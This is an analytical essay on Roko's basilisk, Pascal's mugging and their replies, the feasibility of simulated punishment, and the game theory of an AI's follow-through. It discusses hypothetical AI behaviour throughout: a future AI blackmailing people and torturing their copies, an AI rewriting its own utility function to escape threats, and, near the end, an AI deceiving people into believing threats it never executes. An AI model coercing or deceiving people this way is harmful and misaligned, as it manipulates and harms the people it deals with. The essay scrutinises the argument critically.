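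Suppose she decides that follow-through is a thousand times less likely, at 1 in a million. The expected loss falls to 100 days, a tenth of what she would lose by complying, so she should refuse. Making any of the other factors a thousand times smaller would have the same effect. But if somebody then tells her that the AI would torment the copy for a trillion years, the expected loss rises to 100,000 days again.

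| | *q*_R | *H*, in days | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice if *c* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 in 10 million | 1 trillion | 100,000 days | Comply |
| Follow-through a thousand times less likely | 1 in 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 days | Refuse |
| The same, with a punishment a thousand times longer | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 trillion | 100,000 days | Comply |

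The example leaves out the effect on other people. Suppose that a million others refuse, and that her help would raise the chance of the AI's existence by one in a million. If the last three factors keep their original values, helping would add a millionth of a punishment to the total the others can expect, and remove a ten-millionth of one from what she can expect herself. So if she cares about other people as much as herself, complying does ten times as much harm as it prevents, even without counting what she gives up to help.

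### Pascal's mugging

The last row of the table is suspect because it restores the case for complying by making the punishment a thousand times larger, with no evidence for the increase. Anyone who can choose any finite punishment can always choose one large enough to favor complying, so finite stakes don't remove the difficulty that Pascal created with infinite ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later deleted Roko's post, had named this problem three years earlier. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the computer simulation we live in to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3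 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it.

The stranger's story is very improbable. But under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable only as its shortest complete description gets longer. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so twenty extra digits make it about a million times lower. Describing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very few digits, so the stranger can increase the number of victims far faster than he reduces the probability of his story. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

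Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay. He said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over five dollars. He worried about an AI that calculated this way and had no instinct to dismiss the stranger, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal doesn't trust him, so the mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the trade fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion.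 Pascal can then expect 100 happy days in return for a wallet worth one, and he hands it over. He has begun to doubt infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

Each of these two victims has met someone who makes a claim, and the claim is at least weak evidence because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The target of the AI threat has heard no such claim, so any difference between *q*_R and *q*_C comes from her own reasoning about what an AI would do.

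Bostrom's mugger also makes a promise, whereas Yudkowsky's makes a threat. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, this matters because a person can commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail, and then the threat is no longer a problem. No such policy helps against a promise. The future AI makes a threat, so its target might be able to use this policy, but it would protect her only if the AI would take it into account.

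Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that Bostrom's figure was too small to cause the problem he had in mind, because he would happily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. He thought that stakes no larger than the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, cause no special difficulty for ordinary reasoning. A billion years of torment is far below that limit. To reach anything like 3↑↑↑↑3, an AI would need unknown physics or access to a larger universe, which the target would have to count as another improbable factor. The limit only partly helps her, because with *H* at 10⁸⁰ the break-even probability in the example would be 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

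### Ways of refusing to pay

Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, so that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He could have said instead that there is a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, in which case the mugger couldn't keep raising the stakes for ever. Suppose the target's ceiling is 1 million days. The break-even probability is then at least 1 in 1,000, however long the punishment, and her original estimate of 1 in 10 million is far below that.

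The drawback of this reply is that it treats all outcomes beyond the ceiling as equally bad. On the scale of the example, a thousand years of torment already reaches the ceiling of 1 million days, so she would not pay a penny to shorten a billion years of torment to a thousand. She could avoid that by raising the ceiling to 1 trillion days, but then her original estimate would again favour complying. Any particular ceiling is hard to justify except on the grounds that it gives the answer she wanted.

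*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes the same tactic with an AI as the victim. The AI wants only to make paperclips, and someone threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. A 10⁻¹² chance that the threat is credible would be enough to make the AI give in, so it might change its own utility function to become immune. People can't easily change what they care about, and an AI that did so would have escaped the argument without finding a mistake in it.

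The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability instead. If a universe contains *X* people, only a handful of them can decide the fate of all the others, so each person should start by assuming that she is very unlikely to be one of them. Yudkowsky, who calls this a leverage penalty, puts the chance at no more than about 100/*X* on generous assumptions. With *X* lives at stake, the expected number she could save is then at most about 100, however large a number the mugger chooses.

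Yudkowsky also shows that the penalty can make someone reject strong evidence. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the universe. The victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Later, a colleague shows the victim a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the telescope data. He rejects it, because if it were true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people, and his own generation would determine their fate.

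The penalty causes fewer problems when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky estimates that humans alive so far face odds of about 10⁶⁸ to 1 against being responsible for all the life the reachable universe could hold, and thinks ordinary experience provides enough evidence to overcome those odds. He also suggests that the victim under the torn sky could reasonably pay, since the evidence might multiply his tiny probability by a billion, which would bring the expected number of lives saved to about a billion. The victim would then be paying someone he was almost certain was lying, which Yudkowsky admits makes him nervous. In 2013 he knew of no better proposal, but he called the problem wide open.

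The leverage penalty gives the target of the AI threat little help. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that the penalty works when the mugger threatens a vast number of people but fails when he threatens one person with vast suffering. There is nothing unusual about being able to affect your own future. The penalty might apply if the AI made a huge number of copies of the target, since her one decision would then affect them all.

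A simpler reply, which the philosopher Peter Baumann made to Bostrom, is that Pascal should trust the mugger less the more he promises. The LessWrong post from 2010 objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver a large reward as a small one, so Pascal's doubts should mostly concern whether the magic exists. One commenter answered that Pascal would expect the mugger to manage an easy card trick if he promised one, so no single probability can cover every promise he might make. Others replied that a card trick needs no magic, which leaves the original question unanswered.

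*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue to test this reply. Pascal first refuses to give any odds before he has heard the reward, comparing the mugger's request to a game in which the higher number wins and the mugger always goes second. He then offers a formula. The chance that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss is 1 divided by 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so the expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger produces a Boss, who says that 2ˣ other people are silently promising Pascal the same *x* days. The expected reward now grows without limit, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the Boss. He can add 2ˣ to his formula too, and this works, but his only reason for doing so is that he wants to keep his wallet.

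Unlike Pascal, the target has a separate reason to think that the longer the punishment, the less likely an AI is to carry it out in full. Magic might deliver a trillion days as easily as one, but a machine has to use computing power and energy for every additional year of torment, and those resources have other uses. A threat of a trillion years is also hardly more frightening than a threat of a billion. An omnipotent being would have no such limits, so in this respect a wager about a machine is weaker than a wager about God.

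How much weaker depends on how quickly the probability falls. A punishment a thousand times longer has to be at least a thousand times less likely, or the expected loss grows. That may not hold for an AI with enormous idle resources. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this kind of confidence as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It concedes that someone who reasons this way could still take some long shots, and might one day meet evidence strong enough to overcome her initial doubts.

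Most people would probably ignore a chance as small as 1 in 10 million. If the target disregards everything below 1 in a million, she can refuse at once. But we can split any event into less likely ones. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out a few seconds from now. The chance that he will do it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal should still step back. The result of ignoring small probabilities therefore depends on how finely we describe the danger.

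Ignoring small probabilities can also be deadly. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the rate of serious building failures may be around one per million structures a year or lower, because designers, builders and inspectors worked to reduce it. Pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never meet. In these cases people know a good deal about how things fail and which precautions help. The target has no comparable knowledge about punishing AIs, so she can ignore her 1 in 10 million without telling engineers to ignore theirs. Her justification is then the poor quality of the estimate more than its small size.

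Yudkowsky's mugger argues that, since a hole in the sky would persuade his victim, the victim must already give the story some appreciable probability. Yudkowsky replies that he would rethink all his estimates if he saw such a hole, but the mugger has to show it to him, not just ask him to imagine it. The target of the AI threat also has only imagined evidence. If someone presses her for an exact probability, as the mugger presses Pascal, her figure will be a guess, and multiplying it by a trillion won't make it reliable.

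### Ordinary worries about AI

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to dismiss all concern about dangerous AI as a Pascal's wager. He argues that Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, and that high stakes don't make a probability low. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill her, and otherwise expects to live another 10,000 days. Her expected loss is 500 days. If new safety rules would halve the risk but leave her worse off by the equivalent of 10 days, supporting them saves her 250 days in expectation, for a net gain of 240. Her estimate may be wrong, but her reasoning doesn't depend on a tiny probability or an astronomical harm. It also doesn't assume that an AI will single her out for what she did, and it gives her no reason to help anyone build it faster.

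Arguments about AI catastrophe can still take a Pascalian form. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben treats the destruction of humanity as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit once it is plausible enough. He thinks an AI catastrophe meets this threshold and that a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider may not. But he also finds it plausible that humanity might die out because it lacked an advanced AI to protect it, so he cancels the two infinite losses and concludes that we should create AI for its ordinary benefits. If the losses are finite, they cancel only if they are equally large and equally likely. A 10% chance of extinction with AI and a 1% chance without it would leave a strong reason not to build it.

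A risk can also be large when one person has little power to reduce it. If a donation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a billion, the donor will almost certainly make no difference, even if the catastrophe is quite likely. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people in the world, she saves eight lives in expectation. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on reducing such risks with voting and cancer research. One commenter rejects both comparisons because every voter helps to keep democracy working and a cancer researcher has a decent chance of a breakthrough. A donor to AI safety can make a similar argument if her money pays for work that is useful whether or not it turns out to be decisive.

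She has a harder time if her case depends on the number of people who might live in the distant future. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives an extreme example. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming, and that only a brewery with a sideline in vaccines can stop it. The brewery needs £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the story about the brewery one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. The pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation for £2, so he buys it.

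## Whether a future AI could carry out the punishment

The invented example gave the AI a 1 in 100 chance of being able to punish. A better estimate depends first on whether the target is alive when the AI arrives. If she is, the AI can hurt her directly. If she has died, it has to rebuild or simulate her mind from whatever is left, and the prospect of that mind suffering has to give her a reason to comply now.

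### A target who is still alive

In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, using a stricter definition and assuming that such a system arrives before 2100. The AI in Roko's scenario would be far more capable than a general AI, and neither forecast is about punishment. But a target who is 30 now would be 54 in 2050, so she may still be alive then.

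Most of the philosophical puzzles don't arise if the target is still alive. The AI would be hurting the person's own body, so there is little doubt that she could feel pain or that the pain would be hers. It could also question her about what she had known and given. But it would still have to find her, hold her and overcome anyone who tried to stop it.

But her lifespan limits the punishment. In the earlier example, the target would lose 1,000 good days by complying, and a year of torment was about as bad as that loss. The break-even probability is therefore 1 divided by the number of years of torment. For a billion years it is 1 in a billion, but for the fifty years she might have left it is 1 in 50. She should then comply only if refusing raised her chance of punishment by at least two percentage points, which is 200,000 times the illustrative figure of 1 in 10 million.

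To threaten her with more, the AI would have to extend her life. It might use medicine not yet invented or move her mind to a computer. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes one way to do this in *Mind Uploading*. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns to imitate a single neuron and then replaces it, until the whole brain runs on a computer. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive this gradual process. If he is right, a living target could in principle face a punishment lasting as long as the AI had the resources to continue it, and she couldn't dismiss it as something that would happen to somebody else.

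### What is left of a dead target

Chalmers calls rebuilding a mind from records "reconstructive uploading." The records might include brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writing, and other people's memories of her. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a mind from these, because human brains share so much structure that even limited information would rule out many possibilities. A frozen brain would be a better source, but nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information, and few people arrange it.

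Chalmers describes what might be possible, and he doesn't estimate how much information would be enough to reconstruct a person. Most people who have died left nothing like a detailed brain scan. Letters and videos show what someone said and did in front of others, and many different minds could have produced the same records. If someone wrote cheerful emails during a week when they were privately miserable, the AI would probably reconstruct that week wrongly. A more intelligent AI could infer more from the evidence, but it could not recover a memory that had left no trace within its reach.

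The AI would also need evidence that the person it would punish had known about it and refused to help. Someone who privately thinks about the AI and decides to do nothing leaves no record of that decision, unlike someone who donates.

Chalmers was writing for people who hope somebody will bring them back. He points out that billions of people have lived and our successors may not want to reconstruct them all. His own strategy is to write about uploading, hoping they will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong". A target who fears the AI would rather not be reconstructed, so she benefits as information about her is lost over time.

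### Would the copy suffer, and would it be her?

Even if the AI produces an accurate copy, the punishment hurts someone only if the copy is conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no computer could be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious whatever it was made of.

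Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished at one replacement, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, she would go on insisting that nothing had changed even after most of her experience had gone. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that she would stay conscious throughout, so a full upload would be conscious too. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which he grants might be false.

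A conscious copy of you might still be somebody else. If you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, the twin's experiences would be just like yours, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin. Philosophers disagree about what survival requires beyond this similarity.

| View | What has to continue for a person to survive | Would a copy made after her death be the target? |
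|---|---|---|
| Biological | A living brain or body | No |
| Psychological | Memories and other mental states, linked in the right way | Perhaps, if the copy is accurate and records are an acceptable link |
| Closest continuer | Whatever later being is most closely related to her | Perhaps, since the original is gone |
| Derek Parfit's view | A relation that can hold between one person and several successors, and that matters more than identity | Perhaps not, but she might have the same reason to care about it |

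Chalmers gives one argument against the idea that a person survives uploading and one for it. In the first, a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and starts a digital copy. There are now two conscious beings, and it seems natural to say that the one with Dave's body is Dave and should keep his house and friends. If the digital one isn't Dave while the body lives, it is hard to see how destroying the body would turn it into him. In the second, silicon replaces 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so the fully digital Dave at the end should still be Dave. The process could take hours or seconds instead, and it is hard to say at what speed it would become fatal. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive instant uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

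A copy made from a dead person's records has less claim to be her than either version of Dave has to be Dave. It lacks the intermediate stages that might keep Dave alive in the gradual case. Chalmers cites the closest thing to a count of expert opinion, a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. One question was about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that she dies. The survey did not cover uploads, and a teletransporter has complete information about the original, which the AI would lack.

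The earlier example assumed that the target cares about the copy's torment as much as her own. If she cares only about herself and thinks there is a one in three chance that the copy would be her, her expected loss falls by two thirds. The break-even probability for a billion years of torment then rises from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion, which is still tiny. Doubts about identity are therefore enough to dismiss the threat only for someone who is virtually certain that the copy would be another person.

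Even she might care about the copy as she would about a stranger in pain. But that moral concern extends to everyone else the AI might punish. In the earlier example, helping to create the AI raised the risk to others by more than it lowered the risk to the target, so this concern counts against complying.

### Could you already be the copy?

Defenders of the threat respond to the problem of identity by saying that the AI might simulate people who are deciding whether to help it, and that you might be one of those simulated people. You would then not need to ask whether some later copy would be you.

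The philosopher Adam Elga gave the clearest version of this reasoning in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, using a case that doesn't involve AI. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with experiences indistinguishable from his, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. The duplicate receives the same message. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

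Elga argues for equal confidence with an example about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men wake with the same experiences, so each faces four possibilities: he is Al or the duplicate, and the coin landed heads or tails. The toss has no effect on the duplication, so if he learned that he was Al, he should still give heads 10%. Elga then supposes that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes should again give heads 10%, since it would be odd for him to be sure of heads just because he woke up. "Heads, and I'm Al" therefore makes up 10% of the combined probability whether we pair it with "tails, and I'm Al" or with "tails, and I'm the duplicate", so the two tails possibilities must be equally likely.

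Other philosophers have disputed this step. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles of this kind treat uncertainty as known risk and lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* argues that Elga's derivation is circular. Elga himself was uncomfortable with the implication that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains that share his experiences and will suffer if they surrender. The philosophers could then make thousands of duplicates, and he could make millions.

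Even if Elga's principle is right, it gives the target of the AI threat little reason to worry. It applies to people who are confident that their duplicates exist. Elga calls it absurd to extend it to every situation that would feel the same, since you would then have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat. Dr. Evil has a message from a source that never lies, but the target has only a hypothesis. If she thinks there is a one in a million chance that an AI makes duplicates with exactly her experiences, the principle gives her no reason to put the chance that she is one of them above one in a million, however many she imagines.

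The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument doesn't need exact duplicates. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our level survive to gain enormous computing power, almost none of those that gain it run many simulations of their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He would divide his confidence roughly equally among the three.

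Even if a person has a one in three chance of being simulated, the chance that the punishing AI is simulating her to test her is much lower, because a simulator might be interested in history or in something unrelated to us. Bostrom says that simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate, perhaps on moral grounds, but a moral judge probably wouldn't approve of helping to build a machine that tortures people. A simulated person also can't help create an AI that is already running her. Her choice could be connected to the AI's existence only through the original person's choice, and whether that connection matters depends on one's decision theory. Bostrom advises people who suspect they are simulated to keep planning for tomorrow and learning about the world in the ordinary way.

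### What a finite punishment would cost

Bostrom's paper also contains the figures needed to estimate how much computing the punishment would take. He cites two ways of estimating what a human mind requires. One scales up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. The other counts synapses and how often they fire, and gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He also uses a rough estimate, from a 1999 working manuscript by Robert Bradbury, that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second.

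Taking the highest figure for the brain, we can work out what it would cost to simulate a million people for a thousand years:

1,000,000 people × 1,000 years × 31.5 million seconds a year × 10¹⁷ operations a second ≈ 3 × 10³³ operations

(3 × 10³³) ÷ 10⁴² ≈ 3 billionths of a second

Tormenting one target for a billion years would take just as long, because both punishments add up to a billion years of experience. The copy would live through those years much faster than we would.

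These figures are rough. Bostrom puts the mental history of all humanity at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but the numbers in his footnote multiply to about ten times that. The error makes no difference here. Even if a brain needed a trillion times more computing than his highest figure, the planet-sized machine would still finish the punishment in under an hour. Simulating the copy's surroundings would add little, since Bostrom estimates that all the information reaching our senses comes to about 10⁸ bits a second.

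An AI with less computing power could still simulate a long punishment. Bostrom mentions Eric Drexler's design for a processor the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, it could run one mind 10,000 times faster than real time and simulate a thousand years in about five weeks. Simulating a billion years would take 100,000 years. Nobody has built either machine, and the estimate assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious.

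Abundant computing power can't replace lost information. Suppose the target's records leave 100 independent yes-or-no facts about her mind unsettled. About 10³⁰ minds would fit the records, and giving each of them a day of torment would take the planet-sized computer about 350 years. Every ten more unsettled facts would multiply that time by roughly a thousand. The AI could settle for a near match, but she would then have to decide how close a match must be to count as herself.

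If the estimates hold and the AI has enough information, a finite punishment would use almost none of its resources. Even a machine with limited resources could probably inflict a billion years of torment. The AI might still choose not to, since using even a few resources is wasteful if it gains nothing, as LessWrong's article notes.

### Could the punishment go on forever?

An infinite punishment needs infinitely many moments of suffering. The AI could fit them into a limited time only if it could compute infinitely fast, which known physics seems to rule out. Bostrom cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations a second, on about 10³¹ bits of memory. Lloyd's figure limits a computer's speed but not how long it can run, so an AI that could run forever might still punish forever.

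The obvious difficulty is energy, but in 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think infinitely many thoughts with a finite supply. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by Krauss and Starkman, describes his scheme before criticizing it. Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a colder mind could have the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. If a mind keeps cooling as the universe cools, the total energy it uses can stay finite even though its thoughts never end, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

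Waste heat complicates this, because at half the temperature the mind produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature, it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate for longer and longer periods and continue radiating heat while it slept.

Suppose the AI's temperature falls in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, where *t* is time, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Its total experience is then proportional to the integral of *t*⁻²ᵖ, which grows without limit if *p* is at most 1/2. Its total energy use is proportional to the integral of *t*⁻³ᵖ, which stays finite if *p* is more than 1/3. Any value of *p* above 1/3 and up to 1/2, such as 0.4, therefore gives endless experience for a finite amount of energy.

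Krauss and Starkman argue that, in the universe we seem to live in, a mind could not think forever on a finite supply of energy. Measurements from the late 1990s suggest that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space is responsible, space will always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature. A mind could get colder than that only by using energy for refrigeration. Each thought would then require a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

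They think the scheme would also fail in any other universe that expands forever. They calculate that any civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy. A hibernating mind also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.

Their most general argument is about computation. In principle, a computer can work without giving off heat if it runs slowly enough and never erases anything. But a machine made from a finite amount of matter has a finite memory, so it eventually has to erase something or repeat itself. Each operation that gives off heat leaves the machine in a lower energy state, and a finite machine has only finitely many such states.

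The AI could not make the punishment last forever by wiping the copy's memory each night and making it live through the same terrible day again. Wiping a memory is a form of erasure, so it gives off heat and uses up the machine's supply of states. Only a machine that reversed every step perfectly could repeat the day forever, and Krauss and Starkman argue that no machine could do this indefinitely, because it would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings.

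Dyson replied that the core of his proposal still holds if the mind runs on an analog computer instead of a digital one, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). The same work describes the omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe could provide unlimited memory, energy and computing steps before its end. That theory requires a collapse, but the evidence points to accelerating expansion. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) notes that the universe's future depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, which may change with time. In most of the models it considers, life still eventually ends.

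Krauss and Starkman allow for an exception if strong gravitational effects one day let a civilization create new "baby universes" or move information into them, although they consider this far more speculative than the rest of their paper. Bostrom adds that we lack a complete theory of physics and so can't rule out phenomena that would lift the known limits on computing. And if our universe is a simulation, the physics of the universe outside it may be very different from ours. The case against an infinite punishment is strong, but it depends on physics that may be incomplete.

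### How infinity gets back into the table

Even the finite limit is extremely high. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could sustain beings with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. The table shows what different limits imply for the target in the earlier example, who would lose the equivalent of one year of torment by complying.

| What limits the punishment | Years of torment | Break-even probability |
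|---|---|---|
| A natural lifespan | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| The length assumed in the earlier example | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| The energy that a civilization could collect | About 10⁵⁰ | About 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| Nothing | Infinite | Any chance above zero |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice, because nobody can say whether the chance of something is above or below 1 in 10⁵⁰. To reject the threat of a 10⁵⁰-year punishment, the target needs a reason other than the laws of physics to think that no AI would carry it out, or that complying would not make her safer.

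It is also hard to justify deleting the bottom row. Suppose the target thinks there is a one in a million chance that unlimited computing is possible. If it is, she thinks there is a 1 in 10 trillion chance that an AI will have it and punish her forever for refusing. The combined chance is 1 in 10¹⁹. Under Pascal's rules, even that chance makes her expected loss from refusing infinite.

Someone who says the wager works only for an omnipotent being therefore has to be certain that a machine would have limited resources, but the evidence supports only the claim that it probably would. Certainty is hard to justify when even two critics of endless life mention an exception. Any positive credence in unlimited resources is enough to put an infinite value in the decision table.

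An infinite outcome in the table doesn't by itself favour complying, because complying and refusing may then tie, as in Hájek's Pascal's Revenge. The repaired versions of the wager break such ties by comparing the probabilities of infinite outcomes, so her doubts about the AI's resources matter again. Suppose she gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a God who would reward her forever for a religious life, and treats an endless reward and an endless punishment as equally important. God's reward is then 10¹⁶ times as likely as the AI's endless punishment. If God and the AI made conflicting demands, she should ignore the AI.

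## Whether punishing would be worth its cost to the AI

An AI that could torment a copy of the target for a billion years might still have no reason to do it. By the time the AI exists, the target has already helped or refused, and hurting her can't change that. The LessWrong users who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 usually made this objection. Economists and philosophers had already found the same weakness in other threats, such as those of price wars and nuclear retaliation, and some had looked for ways around it.

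### The order of moves

The target first complies or refuses. The AI then comes to exist and decides whether to punish her. We assume that other people will build it whatever she does, because she would have nothing to fear if refusing prevented it from existing. Let *g* be what the AI gains from her help, such as existing a little sooner, and let *k* be what it would lose by punishing her. As before, *c* is what she loses by complying and *H* is the harm of the punishment.

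| What the target does | What the AI does | Result for the target | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Leaves her alone | −*c* | *g* |
| Refuses | Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Punishes her | −*H* | −*k* |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last decision. Suppose the target has refused and the AI now exists. It gets −*k* if it punishes her and 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves her alone. The target can work this out in advance. She expects 0 from refusing and −*c* from complying, so she refuses.

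This assumes that the AI follows causal decision theory and judges each act by its effects. The AI would have liked to receive *g*, but nothing it does now can bring that about. It reasons like the player in Newcomb's problem who takes both boxes because their contents are already settled.

The threat seems stronger than this because there is another stable pair of plans. If the AI plans to punish refusal and the target plans to comply, neither could do better by changing only their own plan. She would suffer *H* if she refused, and the AI loses nothing by its plan because it never has to punish anyone. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the same pattern in a market where an established firm wants to keep a competitor out. In one outcome, the competitor stays out because it expects the firm to start a price war if it opens. They set this outcome aside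 because, once the competitor had opened, a price war would only lose the firm money. Similarly, a target who complies expects the AI to punish her for refusing, though it would have no reason to do so once she had refused.

### Too expensive, or pointless?

People who say that punishing would waste the AI's resources may mean that it would use too many of them or that it would achieve nothing. The first objection depends on the size of *k*, but the second holds for any *k* above zero, because the AI has a reason not to spend any resources on an act that gains it nothing.

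| Cost of punishing (*k*) | Is the cost a serious obstacle? | What the AI does if it gains nothing by punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Leaves the target alone |
| Tiny | No | Leaves the target alone |
| Zero | No | Has no reason to choose either way |

The objection that punishing would use too many computing resources is weak against a very powerful AI, since a planet-sized computer might simulate a billion years of torment in a few billionths of a second. The objection that punishing would achieve nothing is just as strong for that computer as for a much smaller one.

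The bottom row applies to an omnipotent being, for whom punishing would use up nothing. Such a being gets 0 whether it punishes or not, so it has no motive to punish or to refrain, and working backwards doesn't tell us what it will do. If *s* is the chance that it punishes, the target should comply only if *s* × *H* is greater than *c*, but she can't work out *s* from the game.

When *k* is tiny but not zero, an AI with nothing to gain from punishing won't do it, but even a slight motive would outweigh losing a few billionths of a second. The target therefore can't rely on that loss to protect her, and she needs to know whether the AI would have any motive to punish.

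Roko's AI is benevolent, so it would count the target's suffering as a loss, and its *k* would include *H* as well as the computing. In the earlier example, *H* was 1 trillion days of good life. Suppose that each of the 150,000 people who die every day would otherwise have had another 10,000 good days. An AI that arrived one day sooner and saved them all would add 1.5 billion good days. Tormenting a single target for a billion years would therefore cancel the benefit of arriving almost two years sooner. The AI could still gain by making the threat if hardly anyone refused, but once someone had refused, carrying it out would be a large loss by the AI's own standards. An AI that is indifferent to people would have a much smaller *k*, but it isn't the AI that Roko described.

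### Being believed without paying

In a 2014 Reddit statement, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk is that the AI has no incentive to follow through on its threat. Doing so would use resources "at no gain to itself", because punishing someone in the future cannot improve the past.

Yudkowsky then added that a blackmailing AI would much prefer the target to believe the threat without the AI having to carry it out. Suppose a thousand people believe the threat and comply, and another thousand refuse. Once the AI exists, it has the work of the first thousand whether or not it torments the others. He compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by secretly defecting while the other cooperates. For the AI, defecting means letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out.

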